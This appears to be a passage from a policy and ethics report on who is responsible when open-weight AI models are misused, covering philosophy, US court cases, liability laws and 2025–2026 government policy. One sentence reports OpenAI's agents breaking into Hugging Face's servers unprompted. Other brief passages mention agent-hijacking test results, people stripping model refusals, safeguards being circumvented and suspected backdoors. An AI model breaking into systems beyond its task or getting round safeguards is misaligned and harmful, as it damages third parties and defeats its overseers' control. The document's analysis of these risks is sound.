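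Lepora and Goodin allow that complicity may sometimes be the best option. For example, an aid agency may have to supply a warlord to keep refugees from starving. Lepora and Goodin would still call this a wrong that the agency has to answer for. Similarly, a release could do more good than harm and still leave its developer with obligations to the people it harmed.

### Double effect

Aid agencies, like developers, cause harm that they foresee but don't want. The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, says when this is permissible. It has four conditions:

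1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The person does not intend the bad effect.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

Publishing weights normally meets the first two conditions. It usually meets the third too, because benefits such as vaccine research and private medical notes don't depend on anyone's crimes. A developer would fail the third condition if it published a dangerous model so that the resulting attacks would frighten companies into improving their security.

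For most releases, the verdict therefore depends on the fourth condition, so double effect still requires weighing benefits against harms. The doctrine also fits dual-use technology imperfectly. A doctor who gives a dying patient strong painkillers may cause the bad effect directly and can estimate its likelihood, whereas the harm from a developer's release depends on what strangers decide to do.

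The doctrine does add a useful requirement that anyone who can achieve the good effect without the bad one, with reasonable effort or expense, must do so. Good intentions don't excuse a developer that could have filtered its training data or given defenders a head start but didn't.

### The five cases compared

| Case | Argument from agency | What the supplier foresees | Degree of complicity | Double effect |
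|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | Clears the chemist | That some reader may misuse it one day | Very low | Permits it: great benefit, little help to a bomber |
| Class | Clears the locksmith | That a student may turn to burglary | Low | Permits it |
| Crowbar | Clears the shopkeeper, unless knowing help is an exception | This customer's burglary | High | Forbids it: one sale can't justify a burglary |
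| Exploit | Clears the researcher | That criminals will probably use it soon | Moderate, and higher if no patch exists | Depends on how long people had to install the patch |
| Model | Clears the developer | That some unknown users will do serious harm | Moderate or high, depending on the harm and the alternatives | Depends on the benefits and on the precautions taken |

Changing one fact can change the verdict. If the locksmith learns that a student is planning a burglary, he is in the shopkeeper's position. If the textbook gives full instructions for making a nerve agent, the possible harm is too severe for the chemist to rely on most readers being honest. The researcher seems more to blame if waiting a month would have done almost no harm and let thousands of people install the patch, but less to blame if the same exploit was already on a hundred websites.

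A developer's responsibility for misuse depends on what it knew, how severe the harm could be, how easily it could have prevented the harm and how much difference the release made. It bears little responsibility for the misuse of a small model that summarises documents. It bears more if it skipped an easy precaution when releasing a model that can do serious harm, and nobody else offered anything similar.

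### "Someone else would release it anyway"

A developer may reply that its release made no difference. At a US Senate hearing on AI, William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA said that the genie was already out of the bottle. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) finds that industry witnesses at these hearings often called AI development unavoidable. It observes that this belief makes legislators' work easier, because they need not address problems they think nobody can prevent.

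The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist wishes nobody did this work, but says someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover points out that the same excuse would work for a hired killer or a gas-chamber guard, since someone else would take those jobs too. But anyone who judges actions only by their results will find the excuse hard to answer. Kagan (2011) explains in *Do I Make a Difference?* that if my act changes nothing, that view gives no basis for condemning it, even when many such acts together are disastrous.

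#### Small differences

Glover first separates making no difference from making a small one. He imagines 100 hungry bandits who raid a village and each take one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so every bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm.

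By the same reasoning, each developer in a series of model releases is responsible for its share of the total harm, even if its own addition was small.

Publishing a model adds to the harm from misuse even if a rival plans to publish an equally capable one in three months. If the model would lead to $100 million of harm a year, publishing now adds about $25 million. The developer can argue that the other $75 million of the first year's harm would have happened anyway, but only if the rival does publish.

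#### Effects on other people

Glover next replies that refusing can have good side effects. The scientist could do more useful research instead, might influence colleagues, and could campaign against chemical weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Some effects also reinforce themselves, which Glover calls a spiral. For example, when a small party gains votes, it looks more likely to win, so more people vote for it.

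Developers' decisions could produce spirals in either direction. Each release gives the next developer another rival to cite as a reason for releasing, but a company that publicly delays a release for safety reasons, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, makes it easier for others to delay too. The strength of these effects is uncertain, and Glover admits that they won't always be strong enough. A scientist whom nobody listens to, with a large family and no other job offer, may have a good case for taking the job.

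#### Keeping one's hands clean

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) argues that it matters who builds a bad model, even if the developer expects someone else to build a worse one, and that comparing only the two outcomes overlooks the importance of integrity. It relies on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who imagined a traveller finding soldiers about to shoot twenty prisoners. If the traveller shoots one of them, the soldiers will free the rest. Williams thought it far from obvious that the traveller should accept.

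Glover is suspicious of this reasoning because other people may suffer so that one person can avoid doing wrong. If the traveller refuses, nineteen more prisoners die. Glover admires people who cannot bring themselves to kill, but thinks this trait can lead them to the wrong decision.

A developer can use Glover's argument to defend publishing a safer model before a careless rival publishes its own only if going first would persuade the rival to hold back or take more care. The traveller's shot saves nineteen people, but releasing the safer model doesn't in itself stop the rival's release. Even if honest users prefer the safer model, criminals can use whichever suits them.

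#### Owing something without making a difference

A developer may still have obligations even if someone else would have released a similar model. Barry describes ten people who independently dump waste in a river and fatally poison a woman. Any five people's waste would have been enough to kill her, so no one person's waste made a difference. It would be absurd to conclude that none of them owed her family anything. Whether someone else would have released a similar model is therefore a better guide to whether a developer should publish than to what it owes if people use its model to do harm.

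### When the tool supplies the skill

The argument from agency is most convincing when the user does nearly everything. Someone who makes a bomb with the chemist's textbook has to understand it, buy the materials and carry out many difficult steps, and may fail, be caught or have second thoughts at each one. An AI agent can do most of this work after a single request. Anthropic's researcher spent 20 minutes on an exploit that took the model eight hours.

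This doesn't make the user less guilty. In criminal law, Gardner explains, someone who kills with a spring-gun or another complicated mechanism kills directly, and so does someone who tricks an innocent person into doing the killing. A criminal who orders an AI agent to attack a hospital is responsible for the attack, however little effort it took.

But the developer's contribution has grown. One person's greater responsibility doesn't have to reduce anyone else's. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, C is higher when the model supplies skills that the criminal could not have found elsewhere. The developer also can't rely as much on incompetence to stop people who want to do harm. The argument from agency therefore weakens as models supply more of the skill, even though the user still makes the decisive choice.

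The argument that a user's free choice breaks the chain of responsibility fails more completely when an agent does harm that nobody requested. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, for example, no user had chosen the break-in. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) argues that even when nobody seems responsible for what an agent does, somebody often is, because agents act as part of a collaboration with people. Developers are at least partly responsible, and their share depends on decisions such as how much supervision they expect users to provide. Someone who runs an open-weight agent on their own machine without supervising it shares that responsibility.

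### Dividing responsibility along the chain

Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often result from several rounds of modification and redistribution, sometimes in different countries. The documents that come with these models do little to settle who is responsible for what. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models, can pass on information but cannot divide responsibility between a developer and later users. Some developers add a policy that prohibits certain uses, but neither a policy nor a licence will stop a criminal.

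Separating blame, the duty to prevent harm and the duty to compensate makes it easier to divide responsibility. Blame depends on what someone did, knew and should have known. The duty to prevent harm belongs to whoever can do so without undue burden, including people who have done nothing wrong. The duty to compensate can also fall on someone blameless, as when an employer has to pay for damage caused by an employee's careless driving.

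| Party | When it deserves blame | What it can do to prevent harm | When it should help to compensate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | If it ignored serious dangers or skipped reasonable precautions | Test the model, filter its training data, delay release or host it | If its carelessness added to the harm |
| Person who removes the safeguards | If they offer the altered copy to anyone, knowing what it makes easy | Keep the copy private or share it only with known researchers | If the removed safeguard would probably have stopped the crime |
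| Hosting site | Mainly if it ignores clear warnings | Remove copies made for abuse and respond to complaints | If it kept supplying a copy after such a warning |
| Deployer, which runs the model for others | If it ignores obvious misuse by its customers | Filter requests, keep records and close accounts | If ordinary controls would have prevented the harm |
| End user | Fully, if the choice was free and informed | Not commit the crime | First, and for the whole loss |

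A particular release may not fit the table. Someone who removes a model's refusals to study how safeguards fail is doing useful work, and may deserve no blame if they keep the altered copy to themselves. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that a single altered copy can reach many people. The person who publishes it may do more to spread the danger than any individual user. One person can also play several parts, for instance by removing the refusals and then using the model to commit a crime.

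*Beyond the Binary* (2026) gives developers the main responsibility for building safeguards into open-weight models, but describes misuse as too complex for any single organisation to solve. Giving developers the main responsibility seems right for dangers that only they can easily reduce, such as those that come from what a model learns in training. But a hosting site is better placed to remove a model that someone advertises for making sexual images of real people, and a deployer is better placed to notice that a customer is attacking hospitals.

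#### Who pays when nobody can find the criminal?

The end user should be the first to compensate victims, but someone who uses a model to attack a hospital may be abroad, penniless or impossible to identify. Victims then have a reason to seek compensation from those who supplied the model, including its developer. But they may not know which model the attacker used, which makes it hard to prove that any particular developer contributed to the harm.

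Courts have dealt with similar gaps in the evidence. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit his eye. California's highest court made each hunter liable unless he could prove that the shot was not his. This rule would be harder to apply to AI, because both hunters were careless, while some of the developers whose models could have been used may have taken every reasonable precaution. If all developers paid into a compensation fund, victims would not have to prove whose model was used. But careful developers would then pay for careless ones, unless contributions depended on how dangerous each model was.

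### What have courts decided?

American courts have heard several cases about products whose makers knew some customers would misuse them. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony because people used its Betamax video recorder to copy films and television programmes. The Supreme Court ruled five to four for Sony. It held that selling copying equipment does not make the seller liable for customers' infringements if the product is capable of substantial lawful uses.

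The companies in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) also distributed a dual-use product, file-sharing software. They lost because they had encouraged piracy, for instance by courting former users of Napster, which the courts had stopped from sharing pirated music. The Court held that anyone who distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement is liable for the infringement that follows. It added that failing to prevent piracy would not by itself have made the companies liable.

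Both cases concerned copyright, but their reasoning suggests a rough test for AI. A general-purpose model has many lawful uses, so merely publishing it would resemble selling a Betamax. Someone who advertised an altered copy as ideal for hacking companies would be closer to Grokster.

The Court was also reluctant to blame suppliers in two later cases about violence. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) followed a gunman's attack that killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. A victim's family argued that Twitter, Facebook and Google had helped Islamic State by letting its supporters use their services. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies knew in general that the group used their platforms, but had treated its supporters like other users and given no special help with the attack.

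In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico sued American gun companies over weapons that traffickers had taken across the border. A federal law protects gun makers from most such suits, but Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) describes an exception for companies that knowingly break a law on selling or marketing guns and thereby cause the harm. Mexico argued that the companies had aided illegal sales by dealers. The Court unanimously disagreed. According to Weil's *Supreme Court Rejects Mexico’s Effort to Hold American Gun Manufacturers Liable* (2025), it held that merchants are accomplices only if they take deliberate steps to promote the crime, not merely because they know that some customers will misuse their goods.

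The developer in the fifth case would therefore have a strong defence against a claim that it aided the attack on the hospital. It knew that some users would do harm, but it did not help this attacker in particular or want the attack to succeed.

#### Carelessness is a different claim

These rulings don't settle whether a developer could be liable for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. *Smith & Wesson* depended on a federal law that protects gun makers, and AI developers have no equivalent. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* emphasises that even the gun makers did not get complete protection. The Court did not decide whether the traffickers' own choices had broken the causal chain. According to the Federalist Society's summary, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought Congress had meant to leave gun regulation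 to legislatures rather than courts.

The argument from agency is weaker against a claim of negligence. The 1965 *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, says that if conduct is careless because of the likelihood that someone will commit a crime, that crime does not excuse the careless person. For example, a hotel that gives strangers keys to guests' rooms shares responsibility for a resulting theft. In a case over a hacking model, a court would still have to decide how much care the developer owed to strangers, and the victim would have to prove that better precautions would have prevented the attack.

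Developers are more exposed to liability for what they do themselves. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case about pirated books, the harm came from Anthropic's own actions and did not depend on any user's choice. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) quotes the court's view that buying a copy of a book later would not absolve the company of having stolen it earlier.

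#### Newer laws on liability

A California law in force since January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Other defences remain, including arguments about causation and foreseeability, so a developer can still argue that a criminal who instructed the system is to blame.

The European Union's new product liability directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defects even if they took reasonable care. If a defect and a third party both contribute to an injury, the third party's role does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it to others can be liable as its manufacturer, which might include someone who removes a model's refusals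 and publishes the result.

How the directive applies to open weights will depend largely on how courts read its limits. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Courts would have to decide whether that covers a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid service, under a licence that doesn't meet most definitions of open source. Victims would also have to show that a model is defective because others can easily remove its refusals. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so patients injured in the attack might recover their losses from the developer, but the hospital would have to rely on other laws.

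## How have developers and governments decided what to release?

A developer has to decide whether to publish a model before it knows what people will do with it, whereas courts usually judge a release after the harm. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several fairly convincing paragraphs, but held back the largest version. This was the first such decision to attract wide attention. Companies and governments have changed their approach several times since then, often in response to a rival's release.

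### From GPT-2 to gpt-oss

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It published the smallest version, with 124 million weights, straight away, and three larger ones over the next nine months, ending with the full 1.5 billion. The delays gave OpenAI and outside researchers time to study each version before the next came out. But in August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own version of the full-size model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, so withholding the original could no longer keep a model of that size from the public. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

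In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. It gave preventing misuse as one reason for these limits. About a week later, someone posted the files publicly online. This kind of vetting fails if even one recipient leaks the weights, whether through carelessness or dishonesty.

After that, Meta largely gave up restricting access. It published Llama 2 in July 2023 for almost anyone to use, including businesses, and Llama 3.1, with up to 405 billion weights, a year later. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them. He also had commercial reasons. Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models, so it lost little by giving them away, and it didn't want to depend on a competitor's platform as it had on Apple's phones.

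The Biden administration had meanwhile asked the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) whether the government should restrict such releases. In July 2024 the NTIA advised against restrictions for the time being. It found too little evidence either to justify them or to rule them out permanently, so it recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. That advice depended on officials continuing to collect evidence. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the report in January 2025, as *Beyond the Binary* notes, although the government continued to test some models.

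DeepSeek published R1 the same month, and American officials began to worry more about whose models people would use than about what open models could do. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, signed by Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, encouraged open models because they could become worldwide standards in business and research. It left each developer to decide whether to publish.

OpenAI released gpt-oss two weeks later, after the worst-case tests described earlier. According to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), OpenAI approved the release partly because the model was less capable than its best hosted ones, including GPT-5, which came out two days later. Meanwhile, Meta delayed its largest open model and, citing new safety concerns, suggested that it might keep future ones private. The article describes the two companies as converging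 on an unspoken rule that the best models stay closed and weaker ones may be open.

That rule sets no fixed limit on what open models can do. As long as hosted models keep improving, developers can follow it and still publish more dangerous models every year.

### Kimi K3 and the threat of a ban

In July 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in several areas at a fraction of the price, although it was well behind them at hacking. Within days, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that some US officials were again trying to stop American companies from using Chinese open models. The administration had considered four ways of doing so in 2025:

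- putting Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence
- publishing an official warning about the companies, to discourage businesses from using their models
- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches
- restricting the models under the Commerce Department's powers over supply chains

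Officials who thought regulation would hold back innovation had stopped all four. By July 2026 some of these officials had left, and colleagues who worried more about national security had gained influence.

Uko (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that a complete ban would have been nearly impossible to enforce because people could download the weights. The government could more easily have stopped large cloud companies from offering the models, though this would have hurt their customers considerably. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report on how much American businesses use Chinese models. In August 2026, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to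 30 times as much per token. Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor, had built its own model on an earlier version of Kimi.

Supporters of restrictions also had security reasons. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* collects the main evidence. In a 2025 test by CAISI, hijacking attempts succeeded 12 times as often against agents built on DeepSeek's models as against agents built on American ones. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write seriously insecure code when a request mentioned a subject such as Tibet. The Manhattan Institute acknowledges that nobody has publicly shown the Chinese state planted a backdoor in any of these models.

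These are good reasons for a business to be careful. The delivery company DoorDash, for example, told Congress that it treats everything the models produce as untrusted. But these reasons concern harm to the people who use the models, and banning American businesses from using them would do little to stop people who use them to harm others.

The administration settled on a narrower complaint. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the White House accepted ordinary distillation, a common way to make smaller and cheaper models, but treated covert, industrial-scale copying as theft. After technology companies protested, the White House put off sanctions and focused on making American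 open models more competitive, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

### The open letter and Anthropic's reply

Twenty-five companies and organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. They asked the government to avoid premature restrictions on open models and to give startups and researchers more computing power. Three days later Anthropic published Amodei's reply. He denied that the company had ever wanted to ban open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. The two statements agree on more than the public argument suggested:

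| Subject | The letter | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on open weights | Opposes it | Opposes it, since criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses |
| Benefits | Wider access, more competition and more control for customers | Agrees, though on competition only "for some use cases" |
| Control after release | The developer loses it, and altered copies are hard to trace | Agrees, and adds that nobody can withdraw the weights |
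| Distillation | Targeted rules against unlawful copying | Agrees, and wants a crackdown on industrial-scale copying |
| Does openness make safeguards easier to develop? | Yes, because more people can find weaknesses and fix them | Not necessarily, and the opposite is at least as likely |
| Does wide access favour defenders? | Yes, because many teams can find and repair flaws | Not necessarily, especially in biology |
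| Testing | Wants rigorous testing, with protections tied to demonstrated harms | Wants mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models |

The signatories' claim about safety was somewhat more cautious than Amodei's summary implies. They wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important routes to safety, while he objected to the idea that it necessarily helps.

Openness helps people discover weak safeguards, as outside tests of tamper resistance showed, but it also makes good safeguards harder to keep in place. Whether wide access favours defenders depends on how quickly they can fix the flaws they find, as Project Glasswing showed.

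The most important practical difference, in the last row of the table, is whether protections have to wait for demonstrated harm. If they do, the government may learn that a model is dangerous only after thousands of people have copied it. Testing beforehand avoids this, but gives a lot of power to whoever decides which models need a test and what counts as passing.

Many of the signatories would profit from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Microsoft and Dell sell computing, Hugging Face distributes the model files, and Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in startups that need cheap AI. In the same reply, Amodei also called for tighter limits on chip exports to China, which would reduce Nvidia's sales. Anthropic's hosted models compete with open ones. Amodei conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said that had never been his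 goal.

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed companies of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied for restrictions on Chinese rivals. That lobbying is compatible with Amodei's denial, since limits on chips and distillation would hinder those rivals without banning open weights. But commercial interest doesn't fully explain who signed. Google and OpenAI added their names over the weekend after first abstaining, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, although both depend on closed models as much as Anthropic does.

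### The White House testing framework

On 2 June, before the argument over Kimi K3, President Trump had ordered officials to design a voluntary testing programme. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order says that these provisions do not authorise the government to require a licence for publishing a model. Because the threshold depends only on hacking ability, a model could be dangerous in biology without reaching it.

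A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was complete (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), and officials presented it to companies the next day. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the text explicitly avoids restricting open models once developers have released them. That would still allow the government to test the models before release. But *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three people who said that the vetting would not apply to open models at all, and The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* gave a similar account. The White House did not publish the framework, so outsiders cannot check which account is right.

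Chinese companies were never likely to join a voluntary programme, so exempting their models made little difference. Exempting American open models is harder to justify, because nobody can correct or withdraw them if a test finds a problem after release. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that open models did not yet match the best American ones. But 24 days after the White House meeting, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which was nearly as good at building exploits as Mythos Preview, the model that had prompted the administration to speed up its work on testing.

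The framework was still secret in September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say who had taken part. OpenAI said it had submitted its Astra model. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Smaller developers therefore had little chance to object to rules that might later apply to them.

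### Bills in Congress

Several members of Congress wanted compulsory rules. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on 23 July, would require developers of the most capable models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept review by independent organisations. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill was still waiting for a hearing. A Senate draft would go further by imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Both chambers also considered overriding state laws on AI.

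Other legislators focused on competition. A bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The congressional report that Uren describes also recommended supporting American alternatives. Uren considers this the report's best idea, since businesses will otherwise keep choosing the cheaper Chinese models.

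In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring found support in both parties for mandatory safety frameworks, but questioned how much would become law under a divided government. Meanwhile, the White House relied on voluntary promises. Six companies that had signed its AI accord, including Meta and Nvidia, agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

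### China's position

The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights, but had not done so. In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping said that countries should encourage open source, but he also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, therefore rejects some observers' reading of the speech as a commitment to open weights whatever the risks. Chinese policy has long required both development and security without specifying how to choose between them.

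Webster lists several ways open models benefit China. They bring Chinese technology into businesses around the world, may win customers for Chinese cloud companies, and undercut expensive American services. They also suit developers that are short of chips, because users supply their own computing while the developer trains its next model.

Webster thinks Beijing is unlikely to crack down on open-weight models over dissidents having private copies, since the most capable models need expensive hardware and anyone who wants to reach many people in China has to use closely monitored platforms. A serious cyberattack on Chinese interests seems a more plausible trigger. If so, China's tolerance of open weights could end quickly, and countries that had counted on free Chinese models would have little warning.

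China's existing rules deal mostly with problems other than the misuse of dual-use models. *Beyond the Binary* explains that the country's 2023 regulation of generative AI covers both open and closed models but concentrates on matters such as content control and intellectual property. As far as the public record shows, Z.ai chose on its own to delay GLM-5.3.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has set binding rules for general-purpose models, including open ones, since August 2025. Developers who publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must provide to regulators and to businesses that build on their models. They still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of their training data.

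This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the developer then has to test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are public. A common estimate of the calculations needed for training is

6 × weights in use at a time × training tokens.

Llama 3.1 used 405 billion weights and about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, used 37 billion of its weights at a time and 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold, although DeepSeek reported that V3 generally did better than Llama 3.1. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but it first has to notice that the model is unusually capable.

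The Act applies to foreign developers that offer models in the EU. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order a model's withdrawal. But withdrawal does not affect copies already downloaded, and a developer with no business in Europe may ignore the fine. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the Act's voluntary code of practice recognises that developers can hardly monitor open models after release, and encourages them to focus on safeguards before release and on warning later users about risks.

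### What would the main proposals control?

The proposals for open weights intervene at different points, and most have little effect on a model that somebody publishes abroad:

| Proposal | What it controls | Effect on a model published in China |
|---|---|---|
| Permission by default | Nothing, unless there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk | None |
| Rules on use alone | What people do with a model | They apply to users within the country, whichever model they use |
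| Testing above a capability threshold | Whether and how a developer may release its most capable models | None, unless China joins |
| Tiered release | Who gets a model, when, and whether they get the weights | Depends on whether Chinese developers adopt it |
| Safe harbour for scheduled releases | How often American companies publish weights | It gives users an alternative |
| Export controls | Chips, and access to models that are not yet public | They may slow the next model but can't recall the last one |

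#### Permission by default and rules on use

AI Frontiers argues that governments should allow powerful open models unless a model poses an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce at lower cost. It says they should also require fairly strong evidence of that risk, as they would before restricting electricity or the web. Otherwise, people might have to rent an essential technology from a few companies. The article would still accept a rule requiring developers to get outside testing before release and explain their decision.

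*Beyond the Binary* puts the burden of proof on developers, who should publish weights only if they have credible evidence that they can control the risks. When nobody can show that a new model is either dangerous or safe, AI Frontiers' rule permits its release and *Beyond the Binary*'s rule forbids it. The strongest objection to permission by default is that good evidence may arrive too late. AI Frontiers also relied on the view that the best models gave criminals only a negligible advantage. That view was reasonable in August 2025, but the hacking tests of 2026 have made it much harder to defend.

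A government that doesn't restrict release can still punish misuse. Trump's June order directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This approach doesn't restrict honest users, and it works the same way for American and Chinese models. It suits harms that victims notice and officials can trace, such as many fake intimate images. A 2025 American law makes publishing such images a crime and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. But prosecution is a weak defence against attackers in countries that won't extradite them, and it can't undo the harm from a pandemic.

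#### Testing above a threshold

Amodei wants compulsory tests of hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models from startups and universities would be exempt. The FRONTIER Act's independent reviews are based on a similar idea. Reviews of open-weight models would have to be worst-case tests like the ones OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

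The quality of testing depends on the people who do it. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI, which now has a slightly different name, received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had no permanent leader, it had stopped publishing its research, and its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Before giving it the power to stop releases, a government would have to make it larger and more independent. Even then, its decisions would not bind a developer in China, so Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work.

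#### Tiered release

Supporters of tiered release want developers to consider options between hosting a model and publishing its weights, such as giving vetted researchers access first. In November 2026, the consultancy Concordia AI and Z.ai set out the most detailed version in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They recommend judging a release by four things together:

- where and how people will run the model
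- who might misuse it
- what a well-resourced attacker could make it do
- how well society could withstand the harm

The first three determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much of that danger society can absorb. The developer then puts the model in one of three zones. A green-zone model can be published in full, a yellow-zone model needs extra precautions and a restricted or gradual release, and the release of a red-zone model should be suspended. An open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because the developer can't monitor downloaded copies.

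This clearly improves on asking only whether a model is behind the frontier, and developers using the framework are also meant to review how risk builds up over many releases. But it has no numbers for combining the four judgements, and developers apply it to themselves. Its practical example of staged release is GLM-5.3, although Anthropic easily got around that model's safeguards after Z.ai published it. Staged release reduces the final danger only if something changes between stages, for instance if defenders install patches or the developer finds a reason to stop.

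#### A safe harbour for scheduled releases

The Manhattan Institute proposes that Congress give American AI companies the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, the companies would promise to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each model passes an independent risk evaluation. Developers could then plan around American models instead of waiting for occasional releases, and businesses would have an alternative to Chinese models without a ban on those models.

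The models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and old enough that releasing them would not reveal their makers' secrets. The Manhattan Institute admits that few models may meet all three conditions. If Chinese developers publish models capable of dangerous hacking, an American model safe enough to pass the evaluation may be too weak for the defenders who most need one. A fixed schedule would also pressure evaluators to approve each model on time.

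#### Export controls

Export controls can stop a company from sending chips abroad or from letting foreigners use a hosted model, as happened to Anthropic in June. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that they can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only at the right points in the process. A January 2025 Biden administration rule shows the limit of such controls, since it required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

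Chips are easier to control than files because they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. Amodei considers chip controls the most direct way to keep China from training more powerful models, which would also delay the release of any weights it might publish. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that legislators from both parties pushed in November for stricter controls in the annual defence bill. But Kratsios has accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's most advanced chips, and if he is right, the existing controls did not stop Moonshot from developing Kimi K3.

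Only an agreement that included China could subject Chinese models to the same tests before release. Amodei thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible, since a pandemic would threaten China too. An agreement on hacking looks harder, because the US and Chinese governments hack each other.
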